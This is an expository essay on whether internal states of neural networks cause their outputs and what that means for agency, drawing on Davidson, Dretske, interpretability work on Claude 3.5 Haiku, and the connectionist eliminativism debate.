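# When an artificial system's internal states cause its actions, and what that means for calling it an agent

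## What it means for an internal state to cause an action

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a picture, into an output by passing numbers through many simple, connected units. We can explain a network's reply to a sentence in several ways. One explanation cites the sentence, since a different sentence would usually have led to a different reply. Another cites the activity inside the network while it processed the sentence. A third cites the weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next, which training fixed before the network received the sentence.

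*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model Anthropic released in October 2024, completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model continues with "Austin", and that output depends on the input, the model's internal activity and its weights. If Oakland replaces Dallas in the prompt, the model continues with "Sacramento". Partway through the computation, a group of features for Texas becomes active, where a feature is a pattern of internal activity that researchers can tie to a recognisable concept. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and switched on those for California, the model output "Sacramento" although the prompt still named Dallas. The prompt mentions neither Texas nor Austin, and the model can supply them only because of what training did to its weights.

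All of these answers are true at once. The dispute is over which of them name a cause, and whether a cause inside a system makes its output something the system did rather than something that merely happened in it.

### Units, weights and activations

Each unit, or artificial neuron, receives numbers from other units and multiplies each one by the weight of the connection it came along. It adds up the products, adds a constant of its own called the bias, and puts the sum through a fixed function. The result is the unit's activation. For inputs *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, with weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on, a bias *b* and a function *f*, the activation is

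*a* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*).

Most networks arrange their units in layers, and the activations of one layer serve as inputs to the next. In a network that processes images, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the early layers might pick out edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into patterns such as faces. These patterns emerge during training, as an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes mistakes, and are not written in by hand. After training, the weights normally stay fixed while people use the network.

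In a feedforward network, signals travel only from input to output. A recurrent network also has feedback connections, which make a unit's activation at one moment part of the network's input at the next, so activity can continue after the stimulus that started it has ended.

Language models are somewhere between the two. Nearly all of them are transformers, in which some layers process information at each position in the text and others, the attention layers, move information between positions. The model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. The program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Within a single run, signals go forward through the layers, but each token the model has produced becomes part of the input to the next run, forming a loop through the text.

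### Active state and standing structure

A network's active state is its pattern of activity at a given moment, such as its activations while it processes a prompt. Its standing structure is everything that stays fixed while it acts, including its wiring, weights and biases. In the Dallas example, the Texas features are part of the active state, and the connections through which they promote "Austin" are part of the standing structure.

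Something is part of a system's active state if it changes while the system acts. An attention layer, for example, computes how strongly one position in the text draws on another. Engineers often call these strengths "attention weights", and they resemble connection weights, but they are part of the active state because the layer computes them anew for every prompt. The boundary between active state and connections is less sharp in brains than in a trained network. Potter and Mitchell (2025), in *Beyond Mechanism*, a paper on causation in neuroscience, stress that the connections between nerve cells reconfigure frequently, sometimes in real time as the animal behaves.

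"Causal state" and "structural state" are not settled technical terms for the activity and the wiring. "Causal state" already has an unrelated meaning in computational mechanics, a mathematical theory of pattern and prediction. *Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 1999) defines a causal state as a class of past histories that all lead to the same prediction about the future, and causality enters the theory "only in an extremely weak sense". Using "causal" only for the activity also implies that the wiring causes nothing, and whether that is true depends on what causation is.

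### Production and difference-making

On one account, a cause produces its effect or passes something on to it. The philosophers Wesley Salmon and Phil Dowe developed a version in which causal processes carry and exchange a conserved quantity, such as energy. On the rival account, called difference-making or dependence, a factor is a cause if changing it, with the rest held fixed, would have changed the outcome.

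Potter and Mitchell illustrate the contrast with a ball that smashes a window. The moving ball produces the break by transferring kinetic energy to the glass. The strength of the glass transfers no energy, but it still makes a difference to what happens, because a stronger window would have survived. The material of the ball also makes a difference.

*Two Concepts of Causation* (Hall, 2004) argues that production and dependence are both real causal relations and that no single analysis covers them. The argument relies on cases where one relation holds without the other, which are easy to construct in networks. Suppose that unit A suppresses unit B, which would otherwise have suppressed unit C. Then C's activity depends on A, although no signal passes from A to C. Hall calls this pattern double prevention. Production can also occur without dependence. If two units each send C a signal strong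 enough to activate it, C would still be active if either one were removed, even though both signals arrive and both seem to help produce its activity.

On the production account, weights look like background conditions, as the strength of the glass does, because a weight sends no signal and only determines how much an arriving signal counts. On the difference-making account, weights are causes as much as inputs are, because changing either can change the output. Suppose a unit outputs 1 when its sum is above zero and 0 otherwise, and has two inputs of 1, two weights of 0.6 and a bias of −1. The sum is 0.2, so the unit outputs 1. If one input drops to 0, the sum falls to −0.4 and the output is 0. If both inputs stay at 1 but one weight drops to 0.3, the sum is −0.1 and the output is again 0.

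The same test works on full-sized models, but the results are less predictable. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) reports experiments that set a few individual weights to zero. Certain weights proved critical in the language models OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B. Zeroing the largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B was harmless, although they were larger (1.20) than the largest in OLMo-1B (0.83). A weight's size is therefore a poor guide to how much the model depends on it, so researchers have to change the weight and see what happens.

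Some philosophers would reply that all this dependence is real but not causal, because causation is production and nothing else. The *Antipluralism PSA Draft* (2021) defends this view. The view is consistent, but it does not favor activations over weights, as one might expect it to. Potter and Mitchell point out that even a signal between two nerve cells involves no transfer of energy or force as such. The comparison with a moving ball is weaker still for an artificial network. The chip reads both the weight and the activation from memory and multiplies them, and nothing in the physics of that step marks the activation as the one that produces the output. Anyone who counts activations as causes of the output is probably already relying on difference-making.

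A better reason for treating the two differently is that people seldom want a full list of causes. Hall observes that a full list for a forest fire would include the oxygen and the dry wood, though most people would mention only the lightning. Potter and Mitchell accept that a window's strength usually doesn't need mentioning, because it is a generic and familiar property. They deny that this is true of connection weights in a brain, because those weights are specific to each neuron, and nobody could tell from the incoming signals alone whether the neuron will fire. Following the neuroscientist Peter Tse, they call the weights "criterial" causes, because they set the criteria that an input must meet. The same applies to Claude 3.5 Haiku, since nobody could predict "Austin" from the Dallas prompt without the weights.

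Aliya Rumana, a philosopher at the University of Texas at El Paso, objects in *Beyond Newtonian causation in neuroscience*, a written exchange with Mitchell and Tse in The Transmitter, that it can mislead to call both structure and activity causes. For Rumana, structure explains how a performance is possible, while activity explains how it comes about on a given occasion. Rumana adds that neuroscientists rarely establish a neuron's criteria by altering its structure, because their tools aren't fine enough, and that they mostly vary the task and watch how the neuron responds.

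The distinction between possible and actual is useful for artificial networks, but the remark about tools does not apply to them, because anyone who has the weights can edit a single one. Claude's weights are the same when it outputs "Austin" and when it outputs "Sacramento", so the input and the active state, rather than the weights, explain why it output one word and not the other. The weights and the training that set them explain why Claude outputs "Austin" when an untrained network of the same design, given the same prompt, would output nonsense. This is close to the line the philosopher Fred Dretske drew between triggering and structuring causes. Both are causes, so Dretske's distinction gives no reason to deny that wiring is a cause.

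None of this requires a final theory of causation. In *Metaphysics of Causation*, Kistler (2025) surveys the main attempts to analyze causation, from laws of nature to interventions and mechanisms, and concludes that none gives a complete reductive analysis, though some can complement each other.

### Why agency is at stake

A person's arm can go up because they raise it, or because someone tickles them in their sleep. According to the causal theory of action, the difference is what caused the movement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* describes this as possibly the most widely accepted theory of intentional action, though it has plenty of challengers. Its modern form comes from Donald Davidson, whose 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" opens the collection *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). When Davidson wrote the paper, many philosophers were convinced that reasons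 could not cause anything. *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a later history of the debate, gives Davidson most of the credit for overturning that consensus.

Davidson's paper claims that whenever someone acts for a reason, there is a "primary reason", which consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. For example, a man flips a switch because he wants to turn on the light and believes that flipping the switch will do it. The paper also claims that the primary reason causes the action. On this theory, a movement is an action only if the agent's own reasons cause it, under at least one description of what happened. If the light also alerts a prowler outside, the man has alerted the prowler, but not intentionally, because no reason of his explains the event under that description.

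The argument for the causal claim is that someone can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Larry, who goes to Gus the Barber. Larry wants a haircut, and he also wants a cream soda, which he believes Gus sells. Either desire would make the trip sensible, but suppose Larry went for the haircut. Something must distinguish the reason he acted on from the one he merely had, and Davidson proposes that only the first caused him to go. Critics of the causal theory have had to draw this distinction another way.

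Davidson also faced a version of the problem about standing structure, the objection that beliefs and desires cannot cause anything because they are states rather than events. He replied that people often name standing conditions as causes, as when they say that a bridge collapsed because of a structural defect or that a plate broke because it had a crack. He conceded that such a condition gives a cause only if we assume that some event came before the effect. For actions, that event is often the onset of a state, as when a driver notices the turn coming up and signals. The parallel with networks is fairly close. The information about Texas and Austin that training stored in the weights resembles the crack in the plate, and the activation of the Texas features resembles the driver's noticing the turn.

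The theory also does not require a second agent inside the first to trigger the causes. Some of Davidson's opponents feared that a person whose actions have causes is only a victim of them. Davidson replied that some causes have no agent behind them, and that a person's own states can be such causes and still make the action free and intentional.

Applying the theory to a network requires showing that an internal state caused the output and that this state was something like the system's own reason. The Dallas experiment bears on the first condition, but it is not evidence that the model wanted anything. Meeting both conditions may not be enough, because a reason can cause a movement in the wrong way, and rival theories of agency don't require such causes. The theory's standard may also be a poor fit for machines. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, notes that philosophers have mostly taken human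 intentional action as their model, which makes it hard to give a positive account of simpler kinds of agency.

### Reading and changing internal states

Larry's two desires have a counterpart in networks, which may contain information that has no influence on a particular output. Researchers need different tools to find the information and to test whether it affects the output. A probe is a small separate model that researchers train to read a piece of information, such as the name of a state, from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. An internal state counts as a representation only if it carries information about something and the system uses the state to stand for that thing.

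To test whether a system uses an internal state, researchers change that state directly and see what happens to the output. Potter and Mitchell call this kind of intervention the gold standard for detecting causes, and neuroscientists use it when they switch neurons on or off in a living animal. In a neural network, one such intervention is patching, which replaces activations from one run with activations from another, such as a run on a different prompt. Another is steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activations. A direction here is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across many units that researchers have linked to some concept.

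Lindsey and colleagues used interventions to check their account of the Dallas prompt. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the "say a capital" features, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" features led to completions that were not capitals. The swap of Texas for California resembles patching, since the researchers had identified the California features from the Oakland prompt. They needed these checks because they had traced the steps in a stand-in for the model, with 30 million features, that is easier to read but copies the original imperfectly. By their own estimate, the tracing method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In the Dallas case, they also found a "shortcut" from the prompt to the answer that operated alongside the route through Texas.

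## A thermostat and the two kinds of cause behind its behaviour

Many older thermostats contain a bimetallic strip, made of two thin metals bonded together. The metals shrink by different amounts as they cool, so the strip bends when the room gets colder. The owner sets a temperature, say 68 degrees Fahrenheit, by moving an electrical contact. When the room cools to that temperature, the strip touches the contact and closes a circuit, which lights the furnace.

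Dretske used this example in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) to distinguish two kinds of cause. The furnace came on at six o'clock because the room had just cooled to 68 degrees, and Dretske calls that cooling the triggering cause. A cold room starts the furnace rather than the washing machine because of how someone ran the wires, and he calls that person's work the structuring cause. In the passage that Potter and Mitchell quote from the book, a triggering cause "causes the process to occur now", and a structuring cause is "what caused C to cause M rather than something else". C is an internal state, such as the bend in the strip, and M is the resulting movement or output, such as the lighting of the furnace.

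A complete account of how a thermostat triggers an action can leave unexplained why someone connected it to do so. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, imagine visiting a friend whose garage door opens as the day gets warmer. The visitors could trace every physical step from the thermostat to the door's motor and still not know why anyone connected the two. The friend may have wanted to cool the house, let the dog out in warm weather, or play a joke.

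For Dretske, behaviour is the whole process of an internal cause C producing a movement M, and M is only its product. If an experimenter pushes a rat's paw onto a lever, the paw moves, but the rat has not behaved, because the main cause of the movement is outside the rat. Behaviour in this sense requires an internal cause, a standard low enough that a thermostat meets it.

Writers differ over whether the structuring cause is the electrician's work or the wiring that resulted from it. The 1988 definition picks out past events. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, adds that such an event is itself a triggering cause of the system's having that wiring. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* counts the wiring itself as the structuring cause. Dretske's own *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004) similarly gives hardware and programming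 as the structuring causes of a cursor's movement, and a movement of the mouse as the triggering cause.

The 1988 usage is clearer for a trained network. Training is the structuring cause, and the weights are the lasting structure it produced. In the Dallas example, the prompt is the triggering cause, and the activity of the Texas features is a C, a stage on the way to "Austin", so the active state doesn't exactly match the triggering cause. When researchers switch on the California features directly, their intervention becomes part of the trigger.

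### Recruitment by an engineer and by learning

Dretske wanted to use the distinction to show that what a belief is about helps explain what the believer does. When a soprano's high note shatters a glass, by contrast, the meaning of her words plays no part, because the glass would have broken even if they had meant nothing.

The account starts with the idea that one state of affairs indicates another if the two reliably go together. Lockery and Stich describe this as a strong correlation, while Ludwig's stricter version requires the indicated fact to be certain, given the indicator and fixed background conditions. For example, an unusually wide fifth ring in a tree trunk indicates vigorous growth in the tree's fifth year, and in a dry region it may also indicate a lot of rain.

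Some researchers would call the ring a representation. *Use and usability* (2026) describes this as the least restrictive concept of representation, on which a person's heart rate represents their level of excitement whether or not the information influences any behaviour. But Dretske holds that a state represents a fact only if it has the function of indicating that fact, and something with a function can fail to perform it. A car's fuel gauge indicates both the amount of fuel and the downward force on the bolts that hold the tank. It represents only the amount of fuel, because that is what people gave it the function of indicating, and a faulty gauge misrepresents how much is left.

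An engineer put the strip in the thermostat's circuit because its curvature indicates the temperature. What the strip indicates therefore helps explain why it controls the furnace, but the explanation depends on an engineer who already had beliefs and goals. For this reason, Dretske accepts that the strip's meaning is derived.

Dretske argues that learning can do the same job without an engineer. Suppose a rat gets food for pressing a lever, but only while a light is on. Before training, some state in the rat's brain already indicates that the light is on but does not make the rat press the lever. Eventually the rat happens to press the lever while the light is on, and food arrives. After enough repetitions, the state that indicates the light comes to cause the pressing. Dretske says the rat has recruited that state as a cause of the movement because of what the state indicates. The state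 acquires the function of indicating the light and becomes a simple belief. The matching desire is the rat's tendency to build such links when a movement brings food.

Lockery and Stich compared this story with what biologists had learned about the sea slug *Aplysia*, which pulls in its gill when something touches its siphon. More than 20 sensory neurons serve the siphon, each responding to touch in a particular region. When experimenters paired activity in one of these neurons with a shock to the tail, the gill's response to that neuron grew stronger than its response to an unpaired one. The slug strengthened an existing connection rather than adding a new one, as an electrician might string a new wire. Lockery and Stich conclude that this makes no difference to Dretske's account, because the neuron's role as an indicator still explains why its connection grew stronger and another neuron's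 did not.

Dretske applies the same scheme to people. A duke stands up because the queen has entered, much as the thermostat turns on the furnace because the room has cooled. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* objects that Dutch uses different words for "because" in the two cases, *doordat* for the thermostat and *aangezien* for the duke. This seems like weak evidence, since a language could have a special word for causes that are also reasons. The paper's better objection, which applies to the duke but not to the rat, is that the queen is a queen only because people treat her as one. The duke helps to keep her one by standing up, whereas the room's temperature at the moment of switching doesn't depend on how anyone regards it.

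### Which side a trained network falls on

Training an artificial network also changes the strength of existing connections. A toy case shows how closely this can resemble the rat's learning. Suppose an output unit should produce 1 when a light is on and 0 when it is off. It receives signals from a light unit, whose activation is 1 whenever the light is on, and a buzzer unit, whose activation is 1 whenever a buzzer sounds. The buzzer has nothing to do with the light. The output is simply the weighted sum of the two activations, and both weights start at 0. After each trial, a simple learning rule changes each weight by

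Δ*w* = 0.5 × (target − output) × *a*,

where *a* is the activation of the unit at the start of that connection.

On a trial with both light and buzzer, the output is 0 and the target is 1, so both weights rise to 0.5. With the light alone, the output is 0.5, which is too low, so the light unit's weight rises to 0.75. With the buzzer alone, the output is 0.5 when it should be 0, so the buzzer unit's weight falls to 0.25. A trial with neither leaves the weights unchanged. A second round of the same trials brings the light unit's weight to 0.875 and the buzzer unit's to 0.125, and further rounds bring them close to 1 and 0.

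The engineer chose the rule and the targets, but not which unit would control the output. The light unit gained control because its activity correlated with the light, and in this respect the network is like the rat.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) makes a similar case for language models. It compares training with natural selection and says that the function of a configuration of weights depends on its role in minimising the loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the targets. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) also uses function to explain the content of an AI system's states, but drops the usual assumption that the functions are biological. The philosopher Nicholas Shea loosens the requirement further. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), he holds that functions can come from learning, design or stabilisation, provided that the internal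 states reliably guide successful behaviour. If he is right, it matters less whether an engineer or a learning process recruited the states, since either can supply a function.

There are also reasons to group the network with the thermostat. Engineers choose the loss and the training data, so one could say that a network's functions are as derived as a chess program's goal of winning. The rat's reward is food, which it needs to stay alive, whereas a low loss is what the engineers want.

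The rat's brain also already had a state that indicated the light, whereas a deep network starts with random weights, and training has to build most of its useful indicators, such as the features for Texas, as well as connect them to the output. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues more generally that theories that ground content in selection for guiding behaviour begin with a system that already uses its states, so they don't explain how such a system first arises. Showing that training selected a state because it lowered the loss may therefore not be enough to show when, or whether, the network began to use that state to stand for something.

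The model seems more like a learner than a thermostat on the narrow question of recruitment, because nobody at Anthropic picked out the Texas features and connected them to "Austin" the way an engineer connects a thermostat's strip to a furnace. But this doesn't give the model a purpose of its own, and in that respect it is still closer to the thermostat.

### Whether meaning does any work

If a state gets its meaning from its history, it is hard to see how that meaning could cause anything now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* explains the problem with Dretske's example of a vending machine. A coin is a real quarter only if it came from a United States mint, but the machine responds only to features that a good counterfeit would share. *It Is What You Think* quotes a passage in which Dretske compares the problem to a brick breaking a window. The fact that the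 brick was made in Hoboken is irrelevant to why the window broke.

The vending machine also helps explain Dretske's reply. People built it to accept objects with those physical features because nearly all such objects are quarters. The coins' history therefore helps explain why the machine works as it does, although its mechanism can't detect that history. In *Mental Causation* (1999), Dretske accepts that meaning depends on things outside the system and that causation depends on what is inside it, but he denies that this makes meaning idle. That conclusion also requires the premise that reasons cause the behaviour they explain, which he rejects. Here he departs from Davidson, who held that the reason someone acted on is the one that caused the action. Dretske's rejection of the premise is also hard to reconcile with his 2004 paper, in which facts about representation can be structuring causes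 of behaviour while biological events trigger it. Perhaps in 1999 he meant only that reasons don't trigger behaviour.

Ludwig objects that even this reply gets the order of events wrong. On Dretske's account, a state acquires its function only once the system has recruited it to cause a movement. By then the wiring is already in place, so the function can't explain how it got there. The wiring is there because the state indicated something earlier, before it represented anything. Ludwig considers the defence that citing a belief's meaning at least points us to those earlier facts, and answers that we might as well cite them directly.

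Ludwig also imagines a person who has existed for exactly five minutes. We would readily explain this person's behaviour by reasons, although they have no learning history. Similarly, if a random number generator happened to produce Claude's exact weights, the resulting model would also output "Austin", and suppressing its Texas features would have the same effects. Interventions test what a state does in the present structure, but they can't show that it has a function in Dretske's sense, because that depends on how the structure came about.

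Beliefs are also more flexible than the link between a light and a lever. Someone who believes you have insulted them might return the insult, hit you, plan revenge or do nothing, depending on their other beliefs and desires. Ludwig argues that a history of recruitment for one movement can't explain all these responses. On a more sophisticated account, learning recruits the state for a flexible role, but Ludwig doubts that simple reinforcement could produce one. Modern networks give some reason to think that training can, at least in part. The Texas features contribute to "Austin" only when other features indicate that the answer should be a capital, and nobody programmed that dependence by hand.

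Another objection, drawn from the thermostat itself, is that indication can't explain a disposition to behave. The strip's curvature varies with the temperature in an orderly way. If the strip warmed and cooled with the room but kept its shape, the room would still affect it, but the strip would never close the circuit. If the curvature matched the temperature by mere correlation, with no causal link between them, the furnace would still come on at the right times. On this argument, the resemblance between curvature and temperature explains the thermostat's behaviour, and the causal link matters only because it normally maintains that resemblance.

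A defender of Dretske can partly answer this by saying that if indication is only reliable correlation, as Lockery and Stich describe it, a curvature that merely matched the temperature would still indicate it. The rigid strip is still a useful warning, because it carries information about the room in a form that the switch can't use. A network's activations may likewise contain information that a probe can read but the later layers can't use.

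Hofmann and Schulte (2014), in *The structuring causes of behavior*, argue that the real structuring causes are facts about co-instantiation, that is, about which things occurred together, rather than facts about meaning. They first claim that Dretske's view requires meanings so finely divided that they no longer match our ordinary notion of meaning. They then argue that even these meanings explain less than facts about information do, because a state carries information before it has any function. Finally, they argue that facts about co-instantiation, rather than facts about information, shaped the system.

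The toy network fits this last step well. Each change to a weight depended on one unit's activation and the error on a single trial. The rule could not use the general correlation between the unit and the light, or the function that the unit would later acquire. So Hofmann and Schulte seem right about what directly changes a network. Part of Dretske's idea still holds, because those trials linked an internal state to something outside the network, and they explain why this unit rather than the other gained control.

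Even if recruitment gives a state a meaning, it may not settle which one. Lockery and Stich describe a bird that has learned to avoid monarch butterflies, most of which taste foul, and so also avoids viceroys, which look similar but are harmless. Its internal state indicates monarchs, foul-tasting monarchs, and the wider class of monarchs and viceroys. By Dretske's reasoning, the state represents only the foul-tasting monarchs, because the bird learned from those. Lockery and Stich find this odd, because the bird can't tell them from the other butterflies it avoids. If the state represents everything that sets it off, it can never be wrong, so it isn't much like a belief. The label "Texas" for a group of features has the same problem, since a group that is active for Texas may also be active for related things that nobody tested.

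### Structure as a cause in each act

Structuring causes happened in the past, but the structure they produced contributes to every action the system takes. Potter and Mitchell describe this contribution using two further ideas, one of which is Tse's criterial causation. In a brain, the criteria for firing depend on a neuron's electrical state as well as its synapses. Some neurons need a certain number of signals within a short time. Others need signals in a particular rhythm, at two synapses together, or at either of two synapses.

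The threshold unit described earlier, with weights of 0.6 and a bias of −1, fires only when both inputs are active. With a bias of −0.5, one active input is enough to make it fire, since 0.6 − 0.5 is above zero.

Potter and Mitchell use this idea to question what experiments on animals show. Neuroscientists can use light to switch on chosen neurons and reliably produce a behaviour such as feeding, and they often say that those neurons "drive" it. Potter and Mitchell classify the neurons' activity as only a triggering cause, because its effect depends on how the rest of the nervous system is organised. The same caution applies to steering a language model, because the effect of the added direction depends on how the later layers respond to it.

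The other idea is that constraints are causes. The philosopher Alicia Juarrero defines a constraint as something that raises or lowers barriers to the flow of energy "without directly transferring kinetic energy". A riverbank, for example, affects where water goes without pushing it along. Potter and Mitchell count constraints as causes because changing one reliably changes what follows, which is the difference-making test again. They add that constraints make things possible as well as limiting them. A computer's circuits restrict where electrons can flow, and without those restrictions it couldn't calculate anything. On this view, Dretske's structuring causes belong to the history that produced the constraints, and the constraints shape what the system does now.

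A reviewer of their paper worried that criterial causation is just a case of several causes producing one effect together. If so, the picture of neurons driving other neurons would need only more arrows. Potter and Mitchell concede some truth in this, but reply that their concept draws attention to the conditions that make several causes necessary, and to how the system came to have those conditions. The threshold unit supports their reply, because whether it needs both inputs or just one depends on its weights and bias, which a list of the inputs would leave out. This is a good reason to include structure in the explanation, but it doesn't show that criterial causation is a new kind of cause, distinct from difference-making.

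Part of their case applies less well to artificial networks. A neuron's criteria for firing can change within milliseconds, so knowing its earlier criteria is not enough to predict whether it will fire. This difficulty doesn't arise for a language model whose weights stay fixed.

Potter and Mitchell also think that structure can give meaning a present role. On their view, the meaning of an active state lies partly in the connections through which the system interprets it, so meaning makes a difference whenever those connections do. This would answer the objection that meaning does nothing now, but it is in tension with the importance they give to history. A network that had identical weights by accident would have the same connections and respond to its active states in the same way. If present connections are enough for meaning, that network's states have the same meaning without any learning.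 If meaning also requires the right history, as Dretske held, the accidental network would behave identically without it, and history explains only how the trained network came to have its connections.

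## A small network that stores sixteen facts

A trained network stores what it has learned in its weights, but that doesn't mean each fact has its own part of the weights. This matters for explanations by reasons, because when we say that someone acted on one belief rather than another, we seem to assume that the two beliefs are separate things. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) built a tiny network and argued that it contains no such separate things.

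Ramsey and colleagues' Network A has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Each sentence is encoded as 16 digits, eight for the animal and eight for the property, so "Dogs have fur" is 11000011 00001111. The training set had ten true sentences, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have gills", and six false ones, such as "Cats have gills" and "Fish have legs". Ramsey and colleagues trained the network by backpropagation, a standard method that calculates how much each weight contributed to an error and adjusts the weight to reduce it. They stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. If each unit connects to every unit in the next layer, everything the network learned is stored in 73 numbers (68 weights and 5 biases).

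The network also gave correct outputs for two sentences that were not in the training set, "Cats have legs" (true) and "Cats have scales" (false). It probably treated cats like dogs because both animals have fur, paws and fleas in the training sentences. The input codes alone don't explain the result, since the codes for dogs, cats and fish each have four active units and any two of them share exactly two, which makes the code for cats no closer to dogs than to fish. Two sentences are a small test, though, and another training run might have gone differently.

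The network needs its hidden units. Without them, its output would depend on the sum of one amount from the animal and another from the property. Call the amounts for dogs and fish *D* and *F*, and those for legs and scales *L* and *S*. "Dogs have legs" and "Fish have scales" are true, so *D* + *L* and *F* + *S* must both exceed some threshold. "Dogs have scales" and "Fish have legs" are false, so *D* + *S* and *F* + *L* must both fall below it. This is impossible, because both pairs add up to *D* + *F* + *L* + *S*. The hidden units therefore have to respond to combinations of animal and property, and with four of them for sixteen sentences, there can't be one unit per sentence. The sentences also share weights, because two of the input units are active for every sentence and the weights leading from them affect every answer.

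### Beliefs as separate causes

Ramsey and colleagues use the term propositional modularity for a set of assumptions they find in our everyday explanations of people. On this view, beliefs and desires are "functionally discrete, semantically interpretable, states" that help cause behaviour and other beliefs and desires. A state is semantically interpretable if it has a meaning, such as that dogs have fur. It is functionally discrete if a person can gain or lose it more or less on its own, and if it can be active while another such state is inactive. For example, Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator.

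Their main example resembles Davidson's problem of which reason someone acted on. Alice wants to send some e-mail and believes she can do it from her office. She also wants to talk to her research assistant and believes he will be there. Either pair of states could have sent her to the office. In common-sense terms, it is possible that only the wish to see the assistant did so this time, and that the wish to send e-mail would have done so if she had lacked the other one. The same goes for inference. Inspector Clouseau might conclude that the butler is lying because he believes the village hotel is closed, because he believes the morning train is out of service, or because of both.

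Many older models of memory fit this description. A semantic network, for example, represents each stored proposition as a node with labelled links to concepts. A researcher can delete one proposition and leave the rest alone, and a search through the network may finish without activating the node for "Cats have paws".

Ramsey and colleagues argue that nothing in Network A works like this. Each answer depends on many weights, biases and hidden units, each of which contributes to many answers. They conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of a particular proposition helped cause an output. To illustrate this, they trained a second network, Network B, on the same sixteen sentences plus "Fish have eggs". They found differences between the two networks in many places but could not match them to the added fact.

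They add that networks storing "Dogs have fur" may have nothing in common that a theory of weights and units could describe. Common sense treats people who believe that dogs have fur as a real psychological group, but the corresponding networks look like a jumble. *Beyond Eliminativism* replies that a good higher-level description can group together mechanisms that are physically quite different.

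The argument concludes that if the best models of human memory turn out to be like Network A, beliefs do not exist, just as phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off, does not exist. Philosophers call this position eliminativism. The argument covers only models that spread information across many weights, have hidden units with no clear meaning of their own, and are offered as theories of the mind rather than of the hardware beneath it. Ramsey and colleagues thought it was too early to say whether such models were right about people.

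The comparison between the two networks is weaker than it looks, because networks trained separately can differ almost everywhere for reasons unrelated to an extra fact, such as different random starting weights. A better test would be to find the smallest change to the trained Network A that adds "Fish have eggs" without changing its other answers. Network A is also an odd place to look for Alice's two reasons, because it labels one sentence at a time and never uses one stored fact to work out another.

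### Three attempts to find the beliefs

Critics suggested several places where the network might hold separate beliefs. One suggestion was that it does store its propositions separately, but in a way that is hard to see. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, where nobody could find it by glancing at the addresses. Someone who understood the system could still erase that sentence without changing the others. Ramsey and colleagues concede that they can't rule this out for their networks, and that if someone found such a hidden system, "our argument would be seriously undermined". They reply only that critics need to show that it is likely, not merely possible.

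This is a large concession, because separate storage can hide in even simpler networks than theirs. Suppose an output unit adds up two inputs with weights of 2 and 1. The input (1, 1) gives 3, and the input (1, −1) gives 1. Treat these as two stored facts, each the right answer to a question. Both answers depend on both weights, so neither weight belongs to either fact. But we can split the weights into two parts:

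(2, 1) = (1.5, 1.5) + (0.5, −0.5).

For the input (1, 1), the first part gives 3 and the second gives 0. For (1, −1), the first gives 0 and the second gives 1. Removing the second part therefore erases the second fact without affecting the first. So two facts can share the same weights and still be separate in the sense that propositional modularity requires.

The split is this clean because the two inputs are orthogonal, meaning that multiplying them digit by digit and adding the results gives zero. The inputs to Network A overlap much more. "Dogs have fur" and "Dogs have paws" share six active units, and the network's hidden units complicate the arithmetic. So the toy case shows only that we can't rule out a hidden encoding in Network A by observing that every weight helps with many facts.

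Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, also offer a network as a counterexample. On their reading, the 1990 argument depends on the assumption that if the units and connections encoding one representation are active, every other representation encoded in them must be active too. A defender of the argument can reply that any representations that are separate in such a network aren't truly distributed. That reply risks making the argument true by definition, because no encoding that can be separated would count as distributed.

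Another suggestion was that a belief is a pattern of activity in the hidden units. Each sentence produces its own pattern. When "Dogs have fur" enters Network A, for example, the four hidden units take the values (21, 75, 73, 12). Ramsey and colleagues reply that beliefs last. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, though you may not have been thinking about it a moment ago. A network has at most one pattern of activity at a time, and the pattern for a sentence lasts only while that sentence is the input.

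The reply works for stored beliefs, but it doesn't rule out that activity can be an active belief. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes dispositional beliefs, which a person has even while asleep, such as the belief that Paris is the capital of France, from occurrent beliefs, which are active now. In a network, the weights would encode dispositional beliefs and the activations would encode occurrent ones. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, sees no reason to insist on a single account of both. She points out that models built from sentence-like symbols also struggle to explain stored beliefs, because a person has far too many for each to have its own symbol.

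The point about having one pattern at a time is also weaker for larger networks, because one pattern can have several meaningful parts. In the Dallas example, the features for Texas and the features for naming a capital are active together, and researchers can suppress either group.

The remaining suggestion was that a stored belief is a disposition to produce a certain pattern of activity. Dispositions last, as a sugar cube is soluble even when no water is nearby. Ramsey and colleagues accept this but deny that the dispositions in Network A are separate enough. When the network responds to one sentence, they see no way to make sense of saying that its disposition to respond to a second sentence helped while its disposition to respond to a third did not. But Clouseau's beliefs about the hotel and the train must be able to differ in this way.

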